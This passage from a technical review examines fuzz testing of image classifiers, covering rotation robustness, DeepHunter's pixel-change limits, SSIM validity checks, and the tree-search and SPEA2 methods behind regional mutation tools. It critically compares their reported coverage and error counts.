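The random figures are closer to what a user with a tilted camera would experience. In the worst-case figures, an image counts as a failure if any position on the grid fools the network, so they are a better measure of how easily a tester can find errors. Trying just ten random combinations of rotation and shift per image was enough to lower accuracy on CIFAR10 to 20.1%.

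Cropped corners do not explain why the classifiers fail on rotated images. The worst rotation still reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 to 12.4% when black margins kept the whole image in the frame and the networks had been retrained on images with those margins.

They also tested networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to any pixel. On CIFAR10, such a network scored 21.0% against the worst rotation, slightly below the ordinary network's 24.7%. On MNIST, the two were within about one percentage point of each other. Resistance to small pixel changes therefore seems largely separate from resistance to rotation. The training used adversarial noise rather than bright or blurred patches, so the experiment doesn't prove that local mutations would miss every rotation error. But it gives no reason to expect them to find many.

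*Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2022) compared the two kinds of change by looking at which parts of an image a classifier relied on. In one example, a classifier recognised a hummingbird from its head and body. After a rotation, it still labelled the image "hummingbird", which an ordinary test would count as a pass, but it now relied on a flower with a similar outline.

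To find such cases automatically, they reversed the rotation and divided the overlap between the two sets of relevant regions by the total area they covered. In a human evaluation, most participants judged the regions to be different when this ratio was below 0.2. Among images whose predicted class had not changed, affine operators produced the largest share of ratios below 0.2, ahead of pixel-value changes, weather effects, restyling and adversarial attacks. Pixel-value changes mostly gave ratios around 0.5. From these results, they concluded that the operator families expose different errors and that testers need all of them. They took their settings from earlier tools, so some of the gap may come from stronger rotations rather than from moving pixels as such.

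### Current classifiers

Newer networks handle small shifts of the image better, but moving it by one pixel can still change the predicted class. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a one-pixel shift could greatly change the output of the networks of that time. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) repeated the test on newer networks by moving the crop of a larger photograph, so that one line of pixels left the frame and a new one entered. For about 6.5% of images, at least one such shift changed the class predicted with DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. The figure was about 15% with open-CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures.

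Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that rotation reduced ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 67.7% for ResNet-50 and from 83.8% to 75.4% for the newer ConvNeXt-B. They then trained both networks to rely on the same parts of an image before and after it moved. Accuracy on rotated images rose by 0.7 points for ResNet-50 and fell by 0.2 points for ConvNeXt-B, so the problem is not easy to fix through training.

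Results for the CLIP family are milder. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found only minor drops from rotation but much larger ones from changes in viewpoint and scale.

The type of picture matters too. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked vision-language models whether one image was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, was right for 99.5% of pairs of photographs but only 67.8% of pairs of handwritten letters. Guessing would give 50%. Matching pairs is a different task from classification, but the result suggests that success on tilted photographs is weak evidence of success on tilted characters. They also found that the image-processing parts of several models gave similar outputs for characters turned by up to about 30 degrees and less similar ones beyond that.

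### Meaning or convenience?

A tester who worried only about losing the label could keep rotation and cap the angle at 10 or 15 degrees, just as they would cap brightness. The digit experiment by Engstrom and colleagues suggests that this cap would be cautious enough for MNIST.

For whole images, contrast, brightness and blur changes are preferred mostly for convenience. After any number of these changes, a fuzzer can measure the total change by comparing the result with the seed pixel by pixel, whereas rotation requires a second limit and a new reference image. For single regions, there is also a risk to the label, because rotating or shearing a region can break a stroke and turn one digit into another or into no digit at all.

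A fuzzer limited to contrast, brightness and blur can miss a network's failures on slightly tilted pictures. A tester can catch some of these failures by rotating the whole seed a little, checking that the label still holds, and then applying local mutations with the rotated seed as the reference.

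## How is mutation strength limited so that the label survives?

DeepHunter limits mutation strength with two measurements of the difference between an image and its mutated version. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however slightly, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. For an image *s* and a mutated version *s′*, Xie and colleagues require

*L∞(s, s′) ≤ 255 if L0(s, s′) < α·size(s)*

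*L∞(s, s′) < β·255 otherwise*

where *size(s)* is the number of pixels and α and β are fractions between 0 and 1. A pixel can't change by more than 255 anyway, so the first line sets no limit. A mutation that touches fewer than α·size pixels can do anything to them. If it touches more, every change must stay below β·255.

Demir and colleagues stop a series of local mutations when the accumulated change breaks the rule. Li and colleagues check the rule before each further mutation. Mutating several regions at once broke it too often, so they added a fallback that mutates one region at a time.

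The rule assumes that an image can keep its label if a few pixels change a lot or many pixels change a little. Li and colleagues treat changes to a very small number of pixels as harmless, but they do not test this in any of their five research questions.

### A digit and a photograph

Xie and colleagues give no values for α and β. Demir and colleagues cite DeepHunter's limits without stating the numbers, and they had to write their own version of DeepHunter because they could not get the original. Taking α = 0.02 and β = 0.2 for illustration, the rule works out like this:

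| | Digit, 28 × 28 | Photograph, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 50,176 |
| Pixels that may change freely | up to 15 | up to 1,003 |
| Pixels in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid | about 81 | about 5,575 |
| Largest change if the whole cell changes | 50 grey levels | 50 grey levels |

A tester who brightens a whole cell of the digit can therefore add at most 50 to each pixel. In the photograph, the free allowance covers a patch of 31 by 31 pixels (961 in total). The tester could black out that whole patch, which could hide a bird's head or a distant traffic light.

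The grid size determines which part of the rule applies. One cell of an *n*-by-*n* grid covers 1/*n*² of the image, so with α at 0.02 a whole cell falls within the free allowance once *n* is 8 or more. A grid that fine therefore removes the limit on changes to a single cell, even though each cell covers less of the image.

### Measuring from the seed

DeepHunter compares each new image with a reference image, which is the seed until the first affine step, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. If it brightens a cell by 30 in every round, the second round brings the total change to 60, which is above the cap of 51, and DeepHunter rejects the new image. If it compared each image with the one it had just mutated, every step would be below the cap, and the cell would be white after nine rounds.

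This also means that opposite changes cancel out. Brightening by 30 and then darkening by 30 uses none of the allowed change, provided no pixel was clipped.

*HDTest* (2021), which presents a fuzzer for classifiers that encode each image as a very long vector, treats pixel distances as meaningless for judging shifts. This supports replacing the reference after an affine step.

DeepHunter also uses the reference image to decide how many new versions to make from each image in a batch. It estimates how much change an image can still take, which Xie and colleagues call its mutation potential:

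*potential = β·255·size(s) − (sum of all pixel changes so far)*

The sum subtracted in calculating an image's potential is of absolute pixel changes, so brightening and darkening both reduce the potential. Images with more potential get more mutations. An untouched 784-pixel digit has a potential of 0.2 × 255 × 784 = 39,984. Adding 30 to every pixel would use up 23,520 of that, or 59%, if no pixel were clipped at 255.

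The estimate suits whole-image mutations better than local ones. Adding 30 to one cell of the digit uses only 2,430, so the potential stays at 94% of its original value, even though the pixels in that cell can rise by only 20 more levels. A fuzzer that relied on the estimate would keep returning to an image whose altered region could change little further.

### The sixteenth pixel

The total change permitted drops abruptly at the threshold, from 3,825 grey levels when 15 pixels of a digit change (by up to 255 each) to 800 when 16 change (by up to 50 each). It doesn't reach 3,825 again until 77 pixels change, which is almost a whole cell.

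The jump causes problems when mutations accumulate. Suppose the fuzzer has darkened 15 pixels by 200 and then brightens another region by 5. This barely visible change takes the number of changed pixels past the allowance, so the cap now applies to the whole image. The fuzzer rejects the image because the 15 dark pixels exceed the cap, although it would have accepted the brightening alone. Once an image has used its free allowance, nearly every further mutation in another region will fail.

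A smoother rule could lower the permitted change gradually as the number of changed pixels grows, but a tester would still have to choose the curve.

### When a few pixels decide the digit

L0 counts the pixels that changed, which can be far fewer than the pixels in the region. When a fuzzer darkens a cell of an MNIST digit, only the ink changes. If the cell contains a piece of stroke three pixels wide and five long, the fuzzer can erase it within the free allowance. That may be enough to remove the top of a small 9 and leave an open-topped 4.

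In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, or 2.6% of the image. The cap would therefore apply at α = 0.02, but α = 0.03 would allow the change whatever its size.

They then tried to change the labels of 100 MNIST digits under each kind of limit. For each digit, their program looked for the training image of a different class that was closest after small rotations and shifts to line the two up, and used it to alter the original. They made some changes by hand. An attempt succeeded only if more than 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

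| Limit on the change | Method | Digits to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible (L0) | program | 55% |
| 0.3 of the full range, about 76 grey levels (L∞) | program | 21% |
| 0.3 of the full range | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 of the full range, 102 grey levels (L∞) | program | 37% |
| 0.4 of the full range | by hand | 88% |

A fuzzer that brightens or blurs cells at random would do much less damage, because its changes aren't chosen to form another digit. The table also doesn't include β = 0.2. But it leaves out digits that became unreadable, since they have no new label to agree on, and these are just as useless to a tester as digits that turned into other digits. The rise from 26% to 88% also suggests that a tester can't assume it is safe to double β just because the smaller value caused no trouble.

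The cap matters so much on black and white digits because a mutation can darken the stroke and lighten the background at the same time, as blur does. With β at 0.2, a white stroke can fall from 255 to 205 while the background rises from 0 to 50, which leaves a difference of 155. With β at 0.4, the difference can shrink to 53. Even a β of 0.2, which is cautious for a bold digit, is risky for a faint one, because a stroke with a value of 100 could fall to 50 while the background rises to 50, leaving no difference between them.

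### Lost texture and rejected daylight

Blur can remove detail without changing any pixel much. For example, a wide blur can turn a fabric's one-pixel-wide stripes, alternating between 110 and 150, into a flat grey of about 130. No pixel changes by more than about 20, so the cap of 51 doesn't prevent this, and blurring the area again has no further effect. If the stripes distinguished one class from another, the label is lost.

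Blur across a strong edge can change pixels enough to break the rule. In the earlier example of an edge between 40 and 200, a three-by-three box blur changed pixels by 53, and the common Gaussian blur changed the middle pixel by 40. If the blurred region is too large for the free allowance, the rule rejects the box blur and accepts the Gaussian one, although both soften the same edge.

The rule can also reject harmless changes. Adding 60 to every pixel of a dim photograph exceeds the cap, but may well make the picture easier to recognise.

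Researchers who study adversarial attacks have criticised such measures for years. L0 and L∞ belong to a family called Lp norms, which also includes L2, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, questioned whether these norms measure how alike two images look. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that being close in an Lp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. It suggests asking people to pick the images they prefer during the search, but this brings back the human work that testers wanted to avoid. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that no single norm accounts for every aspect of how people judge similarity.

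Tramèr and colleagues use an ImageNet photograph to show that replacing the object in an image can produce the same L2 distance as making the image grainy. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which gave an L2 distance of 19, and then added random noise of exactly the same size to the original photograph.

Two studies offer evidence on how often a fuzzer runs into these failures, but neither settles how well the rule works on single regions. Xie and colleagues report that up to 98% of DeepHunter's mutated images were valid, but this is their best result and comes from whole-image mutations. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* reports that images which passed earlier tools' validity checks were less recognisable than those from its own tool. The comparison relies on automatic image scores, and the researchers had a competing method to promote.

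### Comparing structure instead of pixels

Ben Braiek and Khomh check images with the structural similarity index, or SSIM. With the subscript *s* for the seed and *m* for the mutated image, the usual formula is

*SSIM = [(2·μₛ·μₘ + C₁)·(2·σₛₘ + C₂)] / [(μₛ² + μₘ² + C₁)·(σₛ² + σₘ² + C₂)]*

Here *μ* is the mean pixel value, *σ*² is the variance, which measures the values' spread around the mean, and *σₛₘ* is the covariance, which is high when both images are light and dark in the same places. The small constants prevent division by zero. For pixels from 0 to 255, they are usually *C₁* = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and *C₂* = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. Identical images score 1. Software normally calculates the index in small windows and averages the results.

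The following examples apply the formula inside a mutated region that is too large for the free allowance, with no clipping:

| Mutation | Largest pixel change | DeepHunter's rule, β = 0.2 | SSIM inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 60 to part of a photograph with mean 120 | 60 | rejects | 0.92 |
| Halve the contrast of the 110/150 stripes around their mean | 10 | accepts | 0.82 |
| Flatten the same stripes with a wide blur | 20 | accepts | 0.13 |
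| Add 30 to the black background of a digit | 30 | accepts | 0.01 |

SSIM does better than the pixel rule on the photograph and the blurred stripes. Brightening the photograph doesn't change the variance or covariance, so only the comparison of means lowers the score. Flattening the stripes reduces both the variance and covariance to zero, so the score drops sharply.

The black background, by contrast, has a mean of 0, so the brightness part of the formula becomes 6.5/(900 + 6.5), or less than 0.01. Yet a dark grey square behind a digit need not hide the digit. A few such windows could lower the average over the whole image more than the loss of a short but decisive piece of stroke would.

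Averaging SSIM over the whole image causes a further problem for local mutations. If one cell of a three-by-three grid scores 0 and the rest of a photograph is untouched, the average is still about 0.89. Blacking out the 31-by-31 patch would leave the average at roughly 0.96 with windows 11 pixels wide. A threshold low enough to permit ordinary whole-image changes could therefore pass an image with one ruined region. A tester can avoid this by calculating SSIM only over the mutated region.

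Some evidence suggests that SSIM matches human judgement better than Lp norms do. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) had people rate adversarial images, found the norms unsuitable for measuring visible changes, and recommended image-quality measures instead. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) limited attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers by SSIM instead of an Lp norm. Their images consistently looked better than those from an established attack and fooled the classifiers at least about as often. However, both studies deal with images crafted to fool a network, and an image that looks clean can still show a different digit from the original.

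Ben Braiek and Khomh justify their check by arguing that a very low score means the new image keeps almost nothing from the original. They call the threshold "tuned" but don't give its value, which makes their error counts hard to interpret. One of their search methods found 3,601 errors from 100 MNIST digits, or about 36 per digit, and a stricter threshold might have removed a few or most of them.

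### Ranges tuned by eye

Testers can also limit each operator before the fuzzing starts. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases*, describe how they did this for small pictures of clothing:

1. They set a wide range for the operator's parameter and chose some of the images.
2. They repeatedly drew values from the range and applied them.
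3. They looked at the results to see whether the images had lost their meaning or moved too far from the originals.
4. They narrowed the range and started again, until they had an acceptable lowest and highest value.

A person checking the images can see when blur makes the striped fabric look flat and lower the maximum, even though each pixel changes only slightly. But Merlo and colleagues tuned only translation, scaling and rotation. Their pixel-value mutation was random noise, made deliberately meaningless as a control, so they give no tuned range for brightness, contrast or blur.

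A range can also fail to limit the total change when a mutation is repeated. Their experiment rotated images repeatedly until the network's answer became wrong. Unless the range limited the total rotation as well as each step, some images could have turned much further than anyone had approved.

Repeated local mutations can also change an image too much, because the range limits each step and not the total. The operator settings in MindSpore's fuzzing code, where DeepHunter is listed as the reference, also apply to single steps. Ben Braiek and Khomh limit the total change by checking the combined result with SSIM.

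A single range also has to suit every image. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) uses an average blur with a filter 1 to 5 pixels wide. A width of 1 changes nothing. A width of 5 is wider than most strokes in an MNIST digit, but it only slightly softens a large photograph. The study clips pixel values to between 0 and 255 to keep the images "valid", but an image can meet this condition and still be unreadable. Unreadable images do less harm in this study than they would elsewhere, because it looks for images on which a compressed network disagrees with the original, and this can be detected without knowing the right label.

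### Could a better distance solve the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure perfectly aligned with human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had one could classify a new picture correctly every time by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, and would not need the network under test.

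The proof concerns a distance that sorts every pair of images correctly. A tester only needs a limit tight enough that no image within it has changed its label, although the fuzzer will then also discard many images that kept their label. Riccio and Tonella similarly consider automatic validity checks a useful proxy, but less precise than human judgement.

The smallest change that alters the label differs from image to image, so a single α and β for the whole collection must be strict enough for the seed whose label is most easily lost. These limits are then too strict for the other seeds, and testing finds fewer errors. Testers could instead scale the cap to each seed. If a digit's ink has a value of 100, a cap of one fifth of that brightness would be 20 levels, and the stroke would stay visible even if the background rose by the same amount.

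## How do search algorithms choose the region, the operator and the strength?

A limit on pixel changes rules out some mutations but leaves many. If a tester divides an image into nine regions and allows 30 combinations of operator and strength in each, there are 270 possible single mutations and about 5.3 billion sequences of four. DeepHunter chooses its mutations at random and uses coverage only to decide which images to keep. A search algorithm also uses the coverage from earlier attempts to decide what to try next.

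Guo and colleagues sort search algorithms into four groups. A greedy search repeats whatever has just worked. DeepTest, for example, combines two random transformations and becomes more likely to pick them again if they raise coverage. A feedback-driven walk moves through a generative model's compressed code for an image and adjusts its direction and step size as coverage rises. A tree search explores sequences of choices, and a population-based search keeps many candidates and recombines the best. For local contrast, brightness and blur, Demir and colleagues use a tree search, while Li and colleagues use a population-based search and run a tree search when the population-based search produces too many invalid images.

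### Two players with the same goal

Demir and colleagues treat each mutation as two moves in a game. Player I picks a region from a three-by-three grid, and Player II picks the change to make there. A diagram in the 2020 workshop version of the paper numbers the changes from 0 to 29. The tool has only three operators, so the 30 options presumably include several strengths of each, and Player II would therefore choose the operator and the strength together.

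The two players cooperate. Both get the same reward, which is the increase in coverage from adding the mutated images to the test set. Splitting the choice in two lets the program compare 9 options and then 30, instead of 270 at once.

The game changes a whole batch of images in the same way. The image counts in the experiments are multiples of 64, which suggests batches of that size. If a batch raises coverage, the tool keeps all of it, because finding the useful images would take time. At that size, the test set could gain 63 useless images along with one useful one.

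The workshop version gives another reason for changing regions, besides keeping the label. A change to the whole image may raise coverage through some pixels and lower it through others, so working by region lets the search keep the part that raises coverage.

### One pass through the tree

Monte Carlo tree search comes from programs that play board games. It records the moves tried so far as a branching tree and spends more attempts on branches that have done well. In Demir and colleagues' tool, each point in the tree, called a node, stands for the batch after a particular series of choices. One attempt has four steps:

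1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root, which is the unmutated batch, and follows the highest-scoring option at each level until it reaches the end of the explored part.
2. **Expansion.** It adds an option that it has not tried there, such as the upper left region.
3. **Simulation.** A board-game program would now play random moves to the end of the game. This one stops as soon as it has both a region and a change to make there, because every such pair earns a reward.
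4. **Backpropagation.** It mutates the batch, runs the network, measures the coverage gain and updates the average gain of every node on the path.

The game ends when a mutation breaks DeepHunter's limit on pixel changes.

The score in the selection step is

*score = v + e·√(ln N / n)*

where *v* is the average gain from attempts that passed through the option, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, and *N* is the number of visits to the node above. The second term is large for options that the program has rarely tried, and the constant *e* sets how much that matters.

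Suppose the program has made 20 attempts from the root. It has tried the upper left region 10 times, with an average gain of 0.30 percentage points, and the centre twice, with an average of 0.20. If *e* is 0.1, the scores are 0.35 and 0.32, and the program returns to the upper left. If *e* is 0.2, they are 0.41 and 0.44, and it tries the centre again.

A sensible value of *e* therefore depends on how large the gains usually are, which varies greatly between coverage criteria. Demir and colleagues don't report the *e* they used, though they list their other settings.

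After 25 attempts, the program moves the root to the option with the highest average gain and starts another 25 from there. The search goes at most eight levels deep, enough for four region-and-change pairs. The program keeps the batch with the largest coverage gain so far and adds it to the test set when the search ends.

### How much can 25 attempts reveal?

With 25 attempts spread over nine regions, the program tries, on average, fewer than three of the 30 possible changes in each region. If one strong blur in the centre would raise coverage a lot and the other 29 changes there would do nothing, the program will probably miss the blur and move on to another region. Over all eight levels, it makes at most 200 attempts per batch, fewer than the 270 needed to try each mutation once.

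The search can still beat random choice, but only if it has some reward to learn from. None of the tools raised plain neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a very small digit-recognition network, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their search behaves much like a random one in that case.

The published algorithm also weakens the limit on strength. It adds each successful batch to the pool it draws from and measures pixel changes from the batch just drawn, so an image drawn twice can change by the full limit twice. This would affect only a minority of images if the pool starts with MNIST's 10,000 test digits and gains about 1,000. DeepHunter avoids the problem by measuring changes from the seed.

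### Higher coverage per image

Demir and colleagues compared their tool with DeepHunter and with *TensorFuzz* (2018), another fuzzer that mutates images at random. The comparison used three networks that classify digits and a 20-layer CIFAR10 network called CIFAR-CNN. The target for each tool was about 1,000 images that raised coverage, and every experiment was run three times.

One of their five criteria comes from TensorFuzz. It treats the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer as a point in space, and an image counts as new if its point is farther than a set distance from those of all earlier images. The result is a count, whereas the other criteria give percentages. In this table, the number before each slash is DeepHunter's average gain, and the one after it is DeepSmartFuzzer's with randomly chosen batches:

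| Coverage criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | CIFAR-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (points) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.4 | 0.5 / 2.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 |
| K-multisection (points) | 2.3 / 2.9 | 1.9 / 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 1.4 |
| Neuron boundary (points) | 35.4 / 41.7 | 13.2 / 11.5 | 6.2 / 7.8 | 2.4 / 2.4 |
| Strong activation (points) | 41.7 / 42.4 | 16.7 / 16.9 | 8.4 / 9.0 | 4.5 / 4.9 |
| TensorFuzz coverage (count) | 29 / 205 | 20 / 64 | 19 / 76 | 16 / 42 |

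DeepSmartFuzzer has a large lead only on TensorFuzz coverage, for example 76 against 19 on LeNet-5. Demir and colleagues chose the distance for this criterion separately for each network, because almost any small mutation counted as new with the original distance. They do not report how the lead changes with other distances.

Most of the other differences are small. On LeNet-4, DeepSmartFuzzer's boundary coverage was 1.7 points lower than DeepHunter's, which is less than the standard deviation of DeepHunter's three runs (2.3 points). On CIFAR-CNN the two tied on boundary coverage, although DeepSmartFuzzer used 320 images and DeepHunter used about 1,030.

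Demir and colleagues also tried putting similar images in the same batch. On CIFAR-CNN this raised the TensorFuzz count from 42 to 49, but on LeNet-1 it cut the count from 205 to 111. Similar images may respond to the same mutation in similar ways, which makes a good mutation easier to find but gives the batch less variety.

### More time for one tool

The tools had similar targets for the number of images but not always the same amount of time. Each tool started with a two-hour limit, which Demir and colleagues extended to as much as 24 hours if it was still raising coverage but had produced too few images. DeepSmartFuzzer with random batches needed an extension in five of the 20 combinations of network and criterion, and DeepHunter never received one. The workshop version's abstract nevertheless describes the higher coverage as achieved "in a fixed amount of time". The experiments mostly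 support the weaker claim of higher coverage for a similar number of images, because a random fuzzer can use the time it saves to make more images.

TensorFuzz was at a further disadvantage because it makes images one at a time. Reaching 1,000 images could have taken days, and Demir and colleagues did not extend its time. It often finished with a few images or none.

The workshop version adds a significance test that pools all 60 runs of each tool and gives a p-value of 0.007 for the lead over DeepHunter. The pooled data mix percentage points with TensorFuzz counts. If the researchers entered the numbers as they appear in the table, TensorFuzz coverage accounts for about 96% of the total difference between the two tools, so the test gives little information about the other four criteria.

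### Was it the regions or the search?

The experiment by Demir and colleagues can't show how much of DeepSmartFuzzer's higher coverage comes from mutating regions, because DeepHunter differs in more than mutating whole images. DeepHunter also chooses mutations at random instead of searching for them, and it uses noise and affine transformations. Demir and colleagues also used their own version of DeepHunter, which may have scored differently from the original.

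Four tests would separate the effects of the two main differences, the search method and the area mutated: random choice and tree search, each on whole images and on regions, with the same operators and the same time. These tests would have been easy to run, because DeepSmartFuzzer has a setting for the number of regions, and setting it to one gives whole-image mutations.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested the parts of their search method separately. The method looks for small circles of noise that change a robot's steering. Searching for circles that worked on several camera images at once, instead of one, raised the median success rate from 50% to 57.5%. Directing the search towards influential parts of the image raised it to 70%. These figures don't carry over to brightness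 changes in a classifier's images, but they suggest that using one mutation for several images, as DeepSmartFuzzer does, may improve results as well as save time.

### Nine numbers for three regions

Li and colleagues replaced the game with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a list of numbers, called a chromosome, that describes mutations for all the regions at once. Their example for an image with three regions is (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4), and it decodes like this:

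| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change this region? | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |
| Operator | 2 (brightness) | 1 (unused) | 0 (contrast) |
| Strength level | 2 | 3 (unused) | 4 |

The chromosome changes the brightness of region 1 at level 2 and the contrast of region 3 at level 4. Region 2 stays as it was, and its operator and level take effect only if a later round turns the 0 into a 1.

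This code allows many more combinations than a single mutation does. With nine regions, three operators and four levels, each region has 13 possible states, including no change, so the whole image has 13⁹, or about 10.6 billion, possible states. The code does not record the order of the mutations, although order can matter when a tester blurs one region and brightens its neighbour.

### Three coverage goals at once

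DeepSmartFuzzer raises one coverage criterion per run. Li and colleagues wanted to raise k-multisection, neuron boundary and strong neuron activation coverage in a single run. They used SPEA2 (Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm 2), which does not combine the goals into one score.

It compares candidates by dominance instead. A candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. In its usual form, SPEA2 gives each candidate a strength, the number of candidates it dominates, and a penalty, the sum of the strengths of those that dominate it. Here are four invented candidates with their coverage gains:

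| Candidate | K-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation | Dominates | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | B and D | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | D | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | D | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 4 |

A and C both have a penalty of 0 and survive, although they do well on different gains. To separate candidates with equal penalties, SPEA2 adds 1/(*σ* + 2) to each penalty, where *σ* is the distance to a nearby candidate in the space of the three gains. The added term is at most one half, so it never outweighs a difference in penalties, and it favours candidates whose gains are unlike those of the rest.

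Li and colleagues kept a population of 40 chromosomes and a separate archive of up to 40 of the best. In each of 40 rounds, the algorithm picked parents from the archive, mixed their numbers, changed some at random and scored the results.

They justify the method by saying that the goals conflict, because boundary coverage falls as coverage of the neurons' usual range rises. For one neuron and one image this is reasonable, since the output cannot be inside and outside the range at once. But a test set's coverage never falls when it gains an image, because the targets it has already reached still count. Two of the goals even overlap:

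*boundary coverage = ½·(strong activation coverage) + ½·(share of neurons pushed below their training minimum)*

Any image that raises strong activation coverage also raises boundary coverage. Because these two goals overlap, the search has closer to two separate goals than three, with extra weight on pushing neurons above their maximum.

### When several regions fail together

A chromosome can change many regions at once, and Li and colleagues found that this produced too many images that exceeded the limit on pixel changes.

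Changes that each fit within the free allowance for changed pixels can exceed it together, and the cap then applies to all of them.

Even with the cap in place, an image with more changed regions is more likely to exceed it. If each region's change has an independent 30% chance of going over, an image with one changed region passes 70% of the time, but an image with four passes only 24% of the time. When most candidates fail, the few that pass become the parents of all the others, and the population soon loses its variety.

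Li and colleagues repair a failed chromosome with a tree search like that of Demir and colleagues. The search changes one region and moves on to another only if coverage has risen. The result replaces the failed chromosome in the population. Tree search is slow and becomes less useful later in a run, so the tool gradually uses it on fewer failed chromosomes and discards the rest.

Another improvement divides the space of the three goals into sectors and keeps the best candidates in each, which avoids comparing every candidate with every other. On the two largest networks, it took about 100 minutes less than the tree-search version but usually reached lower coverage.

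### Choosing which images to mutate

Li and colleagues also changed how the tool picks its seeds. Early in a run, it mostly favours images that it has seldom used. Later, it gives more weight to images whose last mutation raised coverage, with the score

*gain^(1/(1 + c⁴/T³))*

where *gain* is the coverage increase as a fraction, *c* is the current round and *T* is the total number of rounds. At the start of a 40-round run, a gain of 1% scores 0.01, and a gain of 0.01% scores 0.0001. By the last round they score 0.89 and 0.80, while no gain still scores 0. The rule thus ends up rewarding almost any progress, which makes sense once large gains have become rare.

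Seed choice can matter a great deal. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) measured the share of seed images that led to at least one error-triggering image. The share was 65% with DeepHunter's selection rule, 7% with TensorFuzz's, and 78% with a rule that spread the attempts more evenly. They mutated whole images, but a regional fuzzer can also spend too many attempts on a few seeds.

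### A large rise and a small lead

The new method at least roughly doubled k-multisection coverage on all six networks that Li and colleagues tested. Two of them, VGG16 and VGG19, are larger classifiers of ImageNet photographs.

| Network | At the start | SPEA2 with tree search | Best earlier tool | Tree search with new seed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 37.8% | 86.5% | 84.0% (DeepHunter) | 86.1% |
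| LeNet-4 | 39.6% | 89.2% | 81.9% (DeepSmartFuzzer) | 85.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 36.3% | 83.6% | 77.9% (DeepSmartFuzzer) | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-CNN | 25.4% | 62.7% | 57.0% (DeepSmartFuzzer) | 62.6% |
| VGG16 | 24.6% | 50.0% | 48.4% (DeepSmartFuzzer) | 50.9% |
| VGG19 | 22.3% | 49.9% | 45.7% (DeepSmartFuzzer) | 48.5% |

On VGG16, coverage rose by 25 points from its initial level, but the lead over DeepSmartFuzzer was only 1.6 points. The abstract's figure of about 12% for VGG16 is also a rise from the initial level, measured on the boundary and strong activation criteria. On strong activation coverage, DeepSmartFuzzer was slightly ahead, at 20.0% against 19.7%.

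The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues kept DeepSmartFuzzer's tree search and changed only the choice of seeds. On VGG16, this simpler tool beat the many-objective method on all three criteria. Of the six networks, it had lower k-multisection coverage on five, but higher boundary coverage on five and higher strong activation coverage on five. The two experiments may have used different settings, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, much of the many-objective method's improvement over DeepSmartFuzzer may come from better seeds rather than from SPEA2.

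A direct comparison of the search algorithms supports the same conclusion. Without the tree-search repair, SPEA2 beat tree search in 12 of 18 combinations of network and criterion, lost in five and tied in one, mostly by small margins. On VGG16, SPEA2 scored 34.9% on k-multisection and tree search scored 34.1%. Li and colleagues did not compare the algorithms with random choice among the same local mutations, which would have shown how much searching adds.

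The many-objective method targets all three criteria in one run, while DeepSmartFuzzer needs a separate run for each. A tester who wants all three may prefer the many-objective method even if it only matches the scores of three separate searches.

### More errors, but not everywhere

Each tool then produced 1,024 images per network, and Li and colleagues counted those that the network got wrong. For the older tools, which ran separately for each coverage criterion, the table gives the highest of the three counts:

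| Network | SPEA2 method | DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 87 | 92 | 101 | 78 |
| LeNet-4 | 74 | 72 | 54 | 30 |
| LeNet-5 | 62 | 48 | 43 | 21 |
| CIFAR-CNN | 662 | 676 | 629 | 622 |
| VGG16 | 547 | 531 | 507 | 481 |
| VGG19 | 535 | 517 | 505 | 496 |

The SPEA2 method ranks first on four networks, but several of its leads are too small to be strong evidence that it is better. On VGG16 it leads DeepSmartFuzzer by 16, but if the counts came from single runs of independent images, two tools would typically differ by about 23 through chance alone. Li and colleagues report averages over several runs, which would reduce the effect of chance, but they don't give the number of runs or the spread.

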